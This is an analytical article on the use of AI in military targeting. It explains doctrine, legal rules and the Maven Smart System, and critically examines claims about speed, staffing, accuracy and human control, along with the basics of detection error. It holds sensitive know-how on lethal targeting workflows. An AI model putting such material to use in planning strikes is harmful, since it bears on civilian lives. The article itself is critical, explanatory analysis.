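# AI in managing the effects of weapons on the battlefield, and human oversight of those effects

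## What managing weapon effects involves

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery for targets, propose weapons, predict harm to civilians, steer munitions in their last seconds of flight and judge the damage afterwards. In current military use, AI mostly means software that learns statistical patterns from large sets of examples, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) examines reported uses in the US programme Project Maven, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and the war between Israel and Hamas.

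This software is used within targeting, a much older procedure in which military staffs choose what to attack, match a response to each target, and check the result. Managing weapon effects is the part of targeting that covers what a commander wants a weapon to do, what else it is likely to do, and what it actually did.

### Effects

An effect can mean the result a commander wants from an action, such as a radar that no longer works, or the physical consequences of a weapon, wanted or not. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of targeting doctrine from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, covers both senses by defining an effect as "a change in the physical or behavioral state" of a target or of the larger system it belongs to. Effects can be direct, such as the wreck of a communications post, or indirect and slower to appear, such as confusion among enemy units that can no longer reach their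 headquarters.

Commanders plan by effects because hitting a target does not always achieve their objective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that if the desired effect is badly stated, a mission can strike the right target at the right time and still miss its objective. In one of their examples, a commander may want to stop enemy aircraft from flying from an airfield but also use the captured runway later, so an order simply to destroy the airfield would defeat the second purpose. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that "destroy" also specifies a duration, since the target must be unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission. He doubts that a general-purpose language model would understand this without training on military vocabulary.

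Allies disagree about how far effects should define a target. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can create a specific physical or psychological effect. The United States recorded a reservation. Its narrower definition requires the target to perform some function for the enemy, so American staff must identify that function before deciding what to do to the target.

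### One strike, step by step

Suppose an enemy radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles stands on a trailer at the edge of a town, thirty metres from a row of houses. The commander wants to fly aircraft through the area for two days. The desired effect is that the radar cannot guide missiles during that time, and whether it is destroyed is secondary.

In the **find** step, a sensor on a satellite or aircraft picks up a signal or shape that might be a radar. At this point, the detection only warrants a closer look. The staff may pursue it, hand it to a slower planning process, keep watching or discard it.

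**Identify.** Analysts direct more sensors at the object to establish what it is and to fix its position accurately enough for a weapon. Because the trailer can move, somebody must keep track of it. If the staff loses track of the radar, it has to fix the position again, and may have to find the radar again first.

**Nominate.** A unit proposes the radar for attack. Intelligence agencies may vet the proposal, but US doctrine makes this check optional and reserves it for targets at high risk of being mischaracterised. The staff then validates the proposal by checking whether the attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, which are the commander's orders on when troops may use force. The staff also checks the no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

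To choose a weapon, specialists calculate how many weapons of a given type the effect requires. They enter the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage they want, and details of delivery such as altitude and angle of fall. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that small changes in circumstances can make these estimates inaccurate, and that the estimates don't account for whether the aircraft will survive to reach the target. For a two-day effect, a small warhead on the antenna or electronic jamming might be enough.

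**Estimating collateral damage.** The staff predicts the harm to the houses and the people in them. This harm depends on the weapon, so if the estimate is too high, the planners go back a step and look for a smaller warhead or another angle of approach. Under US doctrine, a casualty figure alone does not determine whether a strike goes ahead. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the theatre of war, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

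**Approve and attack.** An officer with the necessary authority approves the attack, and the order goes to a crew. Identification continues during the attack. If the radar has driven off and a delivery lorry now stands in its place, the crew must stop.

**Assess.** After the attack, analysts judge the damage at three levels, here the antenna, the radar as a whole and the air-defence network around it. A crater beside the trailer is weak evidence that the radar has stopped working, and even if the radar is destroyed, the sky may not be safe because a neighbouring radar may have taken over. Analysts also examine how the weapon performed and what happened to the houses, and they recommend whether to attack again.

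US forces compress these steps into two standard sequences. For targets that turn up during current operations, joint forces use "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". The "target" step includes the choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate and the approval. The Army uses "decide, detect, deliver, assess", which begins with deciding what to look for. Under that sequence, the staff would have ranked air-defence radars as worth attacking before any sensor picked up this one.

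The strike on the radar differs from a planned strike in the time available. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College write in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that deliberate planning takes place 24 to 96 hours before an attack. They argue that in a large war many mobile targets will have moved before the attack, so staffs will have to handle more of them at short notice, possibly thousands a day. This expected workload is their main argument for using AI.

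### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the three rules that bear most on such a strike.

- **Distinction** (Article 48): the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives.
- **Proportionality** (Article 51(5)(b)): an attack is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
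- **Precautions in attack** (Article 57): attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancelling or suspending an attack that proves unlawful.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its targeting doctrine applies all three principles in its own terms. In the radar case, distinction depends on whether the object is a military radar. Proportionality weighs the probable harm in the houses against two days of safer flying. The two have no common unit, and a program that predicts casualties supplies a figure for only one side of the comparison. Precautions cover the choice of the smaller warhead and the better angle, as well as the crew's duty to stop.

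Facts about a target also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school or shop that becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up positions in it, and may stop being one when they leave. An attack based on a database entry that was accurate a week ago can therefore be unlawful.

Some entries also depend on a legal position. In an example from NATO doctrine, a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post keeps its protected status as long as it still treats patients. The United States objected, arguing that an object either is or is not a military objective and that military use makes it one. Two allies could therefore enter the same facts into the same software and need different answers from it.

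### Automation before machine learning

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Such software always gives the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a short formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed.

Fixed rules can automate parts of air defence. Defenders have very little time to respond to an incoming missile, and they mostly need to know its position, speed and course. Software can help operators detect objects in the sky and compare their movement with limits set by an engineer. Some defensive weapons also fire without a new command. US policy makes specific provision for operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed vessels, provided that they select only equipment,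 not people, as targets. None of this requires machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without containing AI in the current sense. Machine learning can also be used in systems that do not control weapons.

By 2018 US staffs had also automated much of the paperwork on the offensive side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe shared databases, electronic target folders and weapon-calculation programs, though no single tool covered the whole process. Lowrance and colleagues mention an Army system that can check a planned artillery mission against mapped safety restrictions. Officers typically still confirm the result with airspace managers, probably because they doubt the map is current.

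### Where AI can enter

Machine learning extends automation to tasks for which nobody could write adequate rules, especially recognising objects in images. Lowrance and colleagues propose a scheme in which a neural network scans sensor feeds during "find, fix and track" and alerts an analyst to each detection. Other software then pairs the target with an available weapon and checks for friendly forces and civilians nearby. People do the final validation and authorisation. Crifasi's article for the Modern War Institute proposes similar tools throughout the Army sequence, from forecasting the enemy's options to interpreting images of damage. Both are proposals, so neither is evidence of how well AI performs in combat.

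Crifasi, drawing on a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, rules out opaque models, whose results cannot be explained, because a commander must be able to justify an attack as necessary and proportionate. He adds that advanced neural networks need large labelled datasets, which troops in the field often lack. Lowrance and colleagues, by contrast, use deep neural networks and flag doubtful cases for human inspection based on the network's confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 attached to each detection. They concede that a network trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden ones in winter. Such a network can also give a wrong answer a high score, so the error may not be flagged for inspection.

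### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

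The same recognition program could run on an analyst's computer or inside a munition, but a match would have different results. If the program matched an object with "radar", the match would lead to a target nomination on the analyst's computer and to an explosion in the munition.

The classification affects whether a system needs senior approval. The Department of Defense directive that supplies the definition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only nominates targets falls outside that review. Such software, which includes the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, may shape far more attacks than any autonomous weapon does. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that years of diplomatic debate on autonomous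 weapons have drawn attention away from the software that people consult earlier in the process. They also distrust the word "support", because a system described that way may weaken the human role in practice.

Wood and colleagues want critics to say which kind of system they mean, because an objection to autonomous weapons may not apply to decision support, and vice versa. One objection to autonomous weapons is that no person chose the target. With decision support a person does choose, and the worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

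### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI often sort systems by the human's role. With a person "in the loop", the system cannot attack until somebody approves. With a person "on the loop", it can attack by itself while somebody watches and can intervene. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene once the system is running.

Sources use different terms for similar arrangements. Lowrance and colleagues reserve the final decision to attack for a human and call this "in-the-loop". The Modern War Institute article also insists that commanders make the final decision on lethal force, but calls this "human-on-the-loop".

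Even if everyone used the labels consistently, they would omit most of what matters, because they show that a person has a place in the process but not what that person knows. Lowrance and colleagues want to avoid a queue of detections waiting for analysts, so they propose a controller that weighs the software's confidence against the commander's tolerance for risk and lets some detections skip inspection. They find the human approval at the end reassuring. Yet under this design the approving officer may be the first person to examine the target, and the strike would count as "in the loop" whether or not an analyst had inspected the detection. A strike on the radar would also count whether the officer studied the images and asked about the houses or cleared it in seconds as the fortieth item on a list.

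The US directive avoids the problem of labels by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many critics prefer the disputed standard of meaningful human control. Both standards depend on the information that reaches the person deciding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw this difficulty even with automatic weather feeds, where an officer may base a risky decision on expired data without knowing whether any forecaster has looked at it.

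## Targeting platforms and what is claimed for them

Officers in the US armed forces increasingly get the information behind a decision to strike through a single program, the Maven Smart System. It is a targeting platform, software that brings data, target lists and weapon options into one interface, and the data-analysis company Palantir develops it for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, pieces together how it works from Pentagon demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. CSIS distinguishes the platform from Project Maven, the wider programme that began in 2017 and also produces software for recognising objects in imagery. The platform displays what that software finds, along with much other data.

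### From sensor to strike order

Maven puts data from many sources on one map, so an intercepted signal from the radar at the edge of a town appears at the same point as a satellite photograph of its trailer. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose history of the project CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since. The feeds include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents, many in incompatible formats. Analysts used to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that staff spent 97 per cent of their time getting data and 3 per cent analysing it. He was speaking from memory, but the imbalance he described was why he wanted software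 to bring the data together.

Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a potential target. Modern collection produces too many images for people to search themselves. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery.

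An analyst reviews the box and accepts or rejects the label. An analyst who accepts the label "radar" has agreed only that the object looks like a radar, and the staff still has to validate it as a target.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a target and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons in the area to strike it, ranked by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. If the target were a radar near houses, a jet ten minutes away would rank above one that needs to refuel first. None of these three constraints favours a smaller warhead, so the top-ranked option could put the houses at greater risk than a lower-ranked one. Other tools may account for that risk. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks that software on the platform can assist.

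The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the same sensors. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes an Army version of the platform that passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval and later stores the damage assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work had previously required eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. At a later conference, he gave the number as "six, eight, ten" (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

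Of these steps, only object detection clearly depends on machine learning. Ranking aircraft by distance and fuel is arithmetic, and putting 179 feeds on one map mostly requires converting formats and obtaining permissions. Much of what officials credit to AI may therefore come from ordinary software that connects previously separate databases.

### What language models add

Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and write summaries. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. An analyst might ask in plain English which radars have moved since Tuesday, rather than filter the map to find out.

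Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that since late 2024 commanders have been able to use AI to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The model behind these functions has been Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon has since fallen out with the company and signed agreements with its competitors.

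Palantir's own material is weaker evidence of what soldiers use. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about conditions on a battlefield, receives proposed plans and moves one forward from the same window. CSIS points out that the scenario was hypothetical and that the functions were still planned when Palantir released the video. A company blog post from March 2026 shows an assistant recommending next steps based on drone detections. The unpublished documents list other tools, including one for asking questions about uploaded documents, one for building assistants and one that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. None of this material shows how often a plan proposed by an assistant has led to a strike, or how often an officer has rejected one.

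The volume of text is better documented. Officials put it at about 6 million pages a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. The software makes the material usable, but an officer who relies on a summary can check only a tiny sample of it against the source pages.

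### From drone video to permanent programme

Project Maven began as an attempt to deal with drone footage that nobody had time to watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared whenever a certain object came into view. The Pentagon approved the project in April 2017, and by the end of that year the team had sent algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them.

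Cukor had hoped that Google would supply both the recognition software and "a kind of Google Earth for war", as Manson calls it in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Cukor then turned to Palantir, which at first did not want to make only a display. Palantir's pilot competed with other companies' pilots and grew into the Maven Smart System.

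The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, then shaped the platform. It began testing the software for targeting in 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. From 2022 the corps also used it to help Ukraine. Kraus reports that the corps passed the Ukrainians 70 possible targets on some days, and 267 on the busiest day. The Americans called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia themselves.

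In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year Maven contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the platform a "program of record" by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) describes the memo. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all its services and those of allies. A former senior defence official told the outlet that it would be "a big deal" if the military began running attacks from the platform, which it had previously used to produce targets for people to review.

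Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command already used Maven when Feinberg wrote. The number of users then doubled, from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Perhaps only a few of them choose targets, since the Marine Corps files its routine situation reports through the platform and other offices want it for logistics and budgets. Evidence of results has grown more slowly than the number of users. In August, sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) complained that the department had disclosed very little about whether the system was moving beyond fragmented deployments. The department's 2027 budget request included more than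 $1.5 billion to widen access to the system.

NATO bought its own version in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026. Poland has agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for software that all its forces will use, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. In April, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out a purchase because he found it unthinkable to give a private company's staff access to a national military database. Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, responded to such worries in an interview that TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* relays from Reuters. He said that customers have full operational control and that neither Palantir nor the US government can switch the software off remotely.

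### Britain's ASGARD and Ukraine's Delta

The British Army's ASGARD covers similar steps with products from several suppliers. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, describes ASGARD's trial at a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. Software from the American company Anduril linked the units, and software from the German company Helsing identified targets. A third program, PRIISM, took the targets through legal review, collateral damage estimation and matching to weapons. Officials said at a briefing that a person remained in the loop. Press reports from the briefing added that the system could technically run without one, and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical views changed.

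ASGARD is part of a "digital targeting web" that the government has backed with more than £1 billion. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* counts 26 companies on the current contract, which concentrates on the "decide" part of the cycle. Spreading the work among them may keep Britain from depending on one supplier in the way the Pentagon depends on Palantir. It also allows errors to arise between companies' products, for instance if one program discards the uncertainty that another attached to a detection.

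Ukrainian forces share a digital map of the battlefield, called Delta, and update it with reports from drones, sensors and soldiers. Ukraine already uses AI tools in its command systems, and its ambitions now resemble the American ones. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, says in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) that he wants a single operating system to recommend decisions to human commanders at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, though Ukraine has yet to finish its own.

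### Five kinds of claim

Companies and armed forces make five kinds of claims about these products: the software is faster, it needs fewer people, it is more accurate, it spares civilians, and humans always decide. The evidence for these claims varies more than their wording. In an exercise, soldiers at least use the product, whereas a demonstration follows a script. Statements about combat use are officials' remarks about a real war, usually without data. Many company statements are not backed by any trial. Several of the examples below come from Shephard Media's *Artificial intelligence*, a trade-press survey that quotes two British-based suppliers, Thales UK and Whitespace.

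| Kind | Claimant | Claim | Evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Adm. Brad Cooper, US Central Command | AI turns some processes of hours or days into seconds | Combat statement | Shephard Media |
| Speed | Gen. Sir Roly Walker, British Army | ASGARD cuts the digital targeting chain from hours or days to seconds or minutes | Statement after an exercise | Drone Wars UK |
| Speed | Thales UK | AI speeds decisions by clearing routine ship tracks from a crowded map | Company statement | Shephard Media |
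| Staffing | 18th Airborne Corps | About 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000 | Exercise | Probasco |
| Accuracy | Whitespace | AI helps people make smarter, more effective decisions | Company statement | Shephard Media |
| Accuracy | Maker of the DART 250 attack drone | The drone flies accurately when an enemy jams GPS | Company statement | Drone Wars UK |
| Less civilian harm | A member of the Maven team | Earlier use of Maven would have saved ten civilians whom a US drone killed in Kabul | Opinion about an event without Maven | Kraus |
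| Humans decide | Adm. Brad Cooper | Humans will always make final decisions | Combat statement | Shephard Media |

No row in the table is based on an independent test. The Maven programme hired a contractor, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously during its development, but Probasco does not report the results. According to her interviews, soldiers noticed when algorithms lost accuracy and switched them off, or asked developers to improve them for different weather. Shephard Media concludes that the field still needs an empirical measure of whether military AI is effective.

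The claims about accuracy are the vaguest. "Smarter decisions" could mean fewer mistaken targets, better use of scarce missiles or just quicker agreement. Jamming resistance is more specific, but a drone that resists jamming can still fly precisely to the wrong building. One Maven veteran told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but Kraus notes that more than half of the project's early detections were wrong.

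Those who claim that the platforms reduce civilian harm rely on hypothetical cases. The Kabul strike took place without Maven, so the team member had to assume that the software would have recognised the victims as civilians and that the crew would have accepted its identification. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting will "inevitably" kill more civilians. Neither side has measured the effect. Both effects could occur together, because better recognition could reduce the harm from each strike while a larger number of strikes increases the total.

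Cooper's assurance about final decisions is a statement of policy, and RUSI considers the actual degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Manson found an officer who described agreeing with the software's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This account is consistent with Cooper's assurance, since a human made the decisions. Mosley's assurance about "operational control" and Helsing's statement that its intelligence platform, Clarity, remains under European authority both concern who can run the software or shut it down. A government with complete control of that kind could still approve targets without looking at them.

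### How much faster?

Cooper did not specify which processes now take seconds. Stanley has been more specific about one step, saying that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with detections already marked.

How much the software shortens the whole sequence depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose finding the radar takes ten hours, and identifying it, choosing a weapon, estimating the harm, getting approval and flying there take another ten. Software that finds the radar ten times faster reduces the total from twenty hours to eleven, and even an instant search would only halve it. For the whole sequence to shrink to seconds, the human checks must shrink as well. The claim of extreme speed is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that humans decide, at least if deciding includes looking at the evidence.

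Claims of fivefold and tenfold gains recur in writing about Maven. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's vision models, told Manson that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures without giving a baseline time, defining the task or citing a test. If the gains multiply, targeting would be fifty times faster than before. CSIS also reports that the number of targets struck on the first day of the Iran war was ten times what was possible before the platform existed. The military was using both kinds of model by then, so a fiftyfold gain in speed would have accompanied a tenfold gain in strikes. Both figures could be true, because aircraft, munitions and approvals also limit how much a force can attack, so a faster search does not imply a proportionate increase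 in military output. Britain's 2025 defence review promises a tenfold increase in lethality over ten years, which is a target rather than a reported gain.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known staffing claim comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Participants find, identify, filter, prioritise and assign targets. Probasco, then writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one of the development exercises. She reports that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the older cell as the most efficient in American history.

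She gives no source for the comparison and doesn't say what "performance" meant. It could have been targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of targets the staff handled correctly, and a small team might match a large one on targets per hour but handle a smaller share correctly. The settings also differed, since the 2003 cell worked in a real war, with an enemy who hid and civilians who moved about, while the corps fired at practice targets.

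The size of the saving also depends on who is counted. At least 21 companies contributed to the software, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. Probasco's team watched several company engineers working beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them to use the system and collecting complaints. Others labelled training images, wrote algorithms, maintained the cloud servers and kept the satellite feeds running. If the figure of 2,000 includes supporting staff and the figure of 20 leaves them out, part of the saving is work that moved to people who aren't counted. Twenty years of improvements in networks and digital maps would also have reduced the staff needed, even without AI.

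A substantial saving in labour is still plausible. Without the platform, the Army staffs that coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data, and they passed requests along by hand, with many chances for error. But Probasco does not provide the evidence needed to support a hundredfold saving in a like-for-like comparison.

Army leaders have since set a more ambitious goal of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, counting targets that the staff dismisses as well as those it chooses. If a cell of 20 divided that work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to reject a haystack that the software had marked as a target, but it would not be enough to establish who lives in the houses beside a radar, unless somebody had done so beforehand.

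### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran in what Washington calls Operation Epic Fury, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure made Maven famous. RUSI believes humans could not have achieved this pace alone, and says the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. Manson, who has reported that Maven was in use, was more cautious, telling Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

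A tenfold increase implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. CSIS names no campaign in which that limit applied and does not explain what set it. A force might have stopped at 100 because its analysts could identify no more, in which case better software would help. It might equally have had too few aircraft within range to strike more, or too few targets worth a missile. A fair baseline would be a campaign with similar forces, enemy and preparation time. The 267 points of interest that the 18th Airborne Corps sent to Ukraine on its busiest day cannot serve as a baseline, because someone else still had to decide whether to strike them.

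Preparation matters most for the first day of a war that the attacker chooses to begin. Staffs can spend months or years assembling files on air bases, headquarters and factories, which do not move. CSIS does not say how many of the 1,000 targets US staffs had prepared before the war, so the total cannot show how quickly anyone found or checked them. Some records were old, and early findings linked the strike that day on a school in Minab to intelligence maps that still showed the site as part of a military base.

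Later totals provide an indirect check. Officials told Terrill's outlet, Military Times, that US forces had used Maven to hit more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and the White House counted over 13,000 after 38 days. After roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, US forces therefore hit about 330 a day over the next three days and about 320 a day for the rest of the period. All three totals are rounded minimums, so these rates are approximate, but the drop after the first day is large. It is consistent with the opening attack working through a stock of prepared targets, but also with a shortage of ready aircraft and missiles after the first wave. The later rate, about a third of the number in the headlines, is probably the better guide to what the US military could sustain with Maven.

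Even a perfect count of targets would not measure the effect of the strikes, because a mistaken strike adds as much to the daily rate as a successful one. NATO's definition of a target also covers anything from a single object to a whole area, so one launcher and one missile factory can each add one to the total. The White House broke down about 38 per cent of its figure of 13,000, listing more than 2,000 command targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. It said that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that news organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

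Stanley called the 38-day total "data-centric warfare" and the result "magic on the battlefield". At the same conference he worried about whether American supply chains could support months of such fighting. High daily totals use up munitions, and a staff that judges itself by the count has little reason to save them. Destroying the radar would add one to the number of targets struck, even if a neighbouring radar took over within the hour, while jamming it for the two days the commander needs might add nothing. Measuring the effect would require counting how many radars were still guiding missiles on the second day and how many aircraft got through.

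## Detecting and identifying targets

A strike is added to the daily count only after somebody has picked out its target in an image. How much an analyst should trust one of Maven's yellow boxes depends on how the recognition model produces it and how rare real targets are in the area the model searches.

### From pixels to a labelled box

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point. A recognition model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable values called weights. Early steps pick out edges and corners, and later steps combine them into larger patterns such as a track, a gun barrel or a dish antenna. At many places in the image, the network then proposes a box around a possible object and gives a confidence score for each label, such as "tank", "lorry" or "radar". Several boxes usually surround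 the same object, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and drops the others.

The weights come from training. People draw boxes around objects in thousands of pictures and label each object, the network produces its own boxes, and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between its boxes and theirs. A paper on autonomy from the Modern War Institute (2026) compares this to a one-year-old who calls every van a car and needs more examples to tell them apart.

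Good labels are hard to get. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the imagery when they got fed up. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's vision models, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. The network learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on, so if labellers marked burnt-out tanks as "tank", it will too.

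The last setting is the threshold, the score below which the software hides a box. Suppose the radar trailer at the edge of the town scores 0.62 and a lorry with a folded crane scores 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5 the analyst sees both, at 0.6 only the radar, and at 0.7 neither, though the model is the same. A commander who fears missing a missile launcher will want a low threshold, and will need more analysts to check the extra boxes.

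The software treats each frame of video as a separate picture, so a box appears or disappears whenever an object's score crosses the threshold. Manson told Hendrix that the early boxes in Somalia flickered on and off and distracted the operators. The team also had to choose between marking objects with an outline and with a solid blob, though a blob could hide a weapon on somebody's shoulder.

A detector's scores may not match how often it is right. Engineers can calibrate the scores, which means adjusting them until, for example, about nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 are correct, but the match holds only for images like the ones they used. A model calibrated on desert footage may be wrong more often in snow than its scores indicate.

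### Four tasks that "accuracy" blurs

Officials and journalists tend to quote a single accuracy figure for work that has at least four parts: detecting an object, classifying it, establishing that it is military, and locating it precisely enough to strike.

Detection separates an object from its background, and classification gives it a label. Software can detect an object without classifying it. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says some US planners think recognition software would be usable in a war at sea even if it showed only that a vessel was there, not which one it was.

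An object's shape is weak evidence of its military status. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in the summer of 2020 in which a program identified a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. In an exercise late that year, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Both identifications counted as successes in training, but in a war they could have led a crew to fire a rocket at a decommissioned or inflatable tank.

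Buildings are even harder to identify, because their use can change while their roofs stay the same. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that, according to Amnesty International's satellite analysis, the school at Minab was inside the perimeter of a naval installation until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and friendly forces in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Those outlines presumably come from lists that people maintain, so a school missing from the lists would not be outlined, however well the vision model worked.

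Locating a target often depends on separate software. Early in the project, the Maven team paired its algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. "You can detect all you want," Frank Whitworth said as director of the NGA in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, but without a precise position "you have a problem". He has also stressed, according to the NGA, that a precise position needs elevation as well as map coordinates. A camera looking down at 45 degrees sees the radar trailer along a slanting line. If the map puts the ground 20 metres too low, that line meets the mapped ground 20 metres past the trailer, and the nearest houses are only 30 metres from it.

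### Precision, recall and rare targets

Recall and precision describe a detector better than "accuracy" does. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

Take an invented district with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A model finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 90 military vehicles and misses 10. Two per cent of the 9,900 civilian vehicles is 198, so the analyst receives 288 boxes, of which 90 are right:

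precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 198) ≈ 31 per cent

More than two in three of the boxes the model draws contain a civilian vehicle, although it rarely mistakes any single civilian vehicle for a military one. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so the model's small error rate on civilian vehicles produces more boxes than its high success rate on military ones. Statisticians call the share of real targets among all the vehicles the base rate.

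Overall accuracy does not show this. The model classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 98 per cent, but a program that flagged nothing would classify 9,900 correctly, or 99 per cent.

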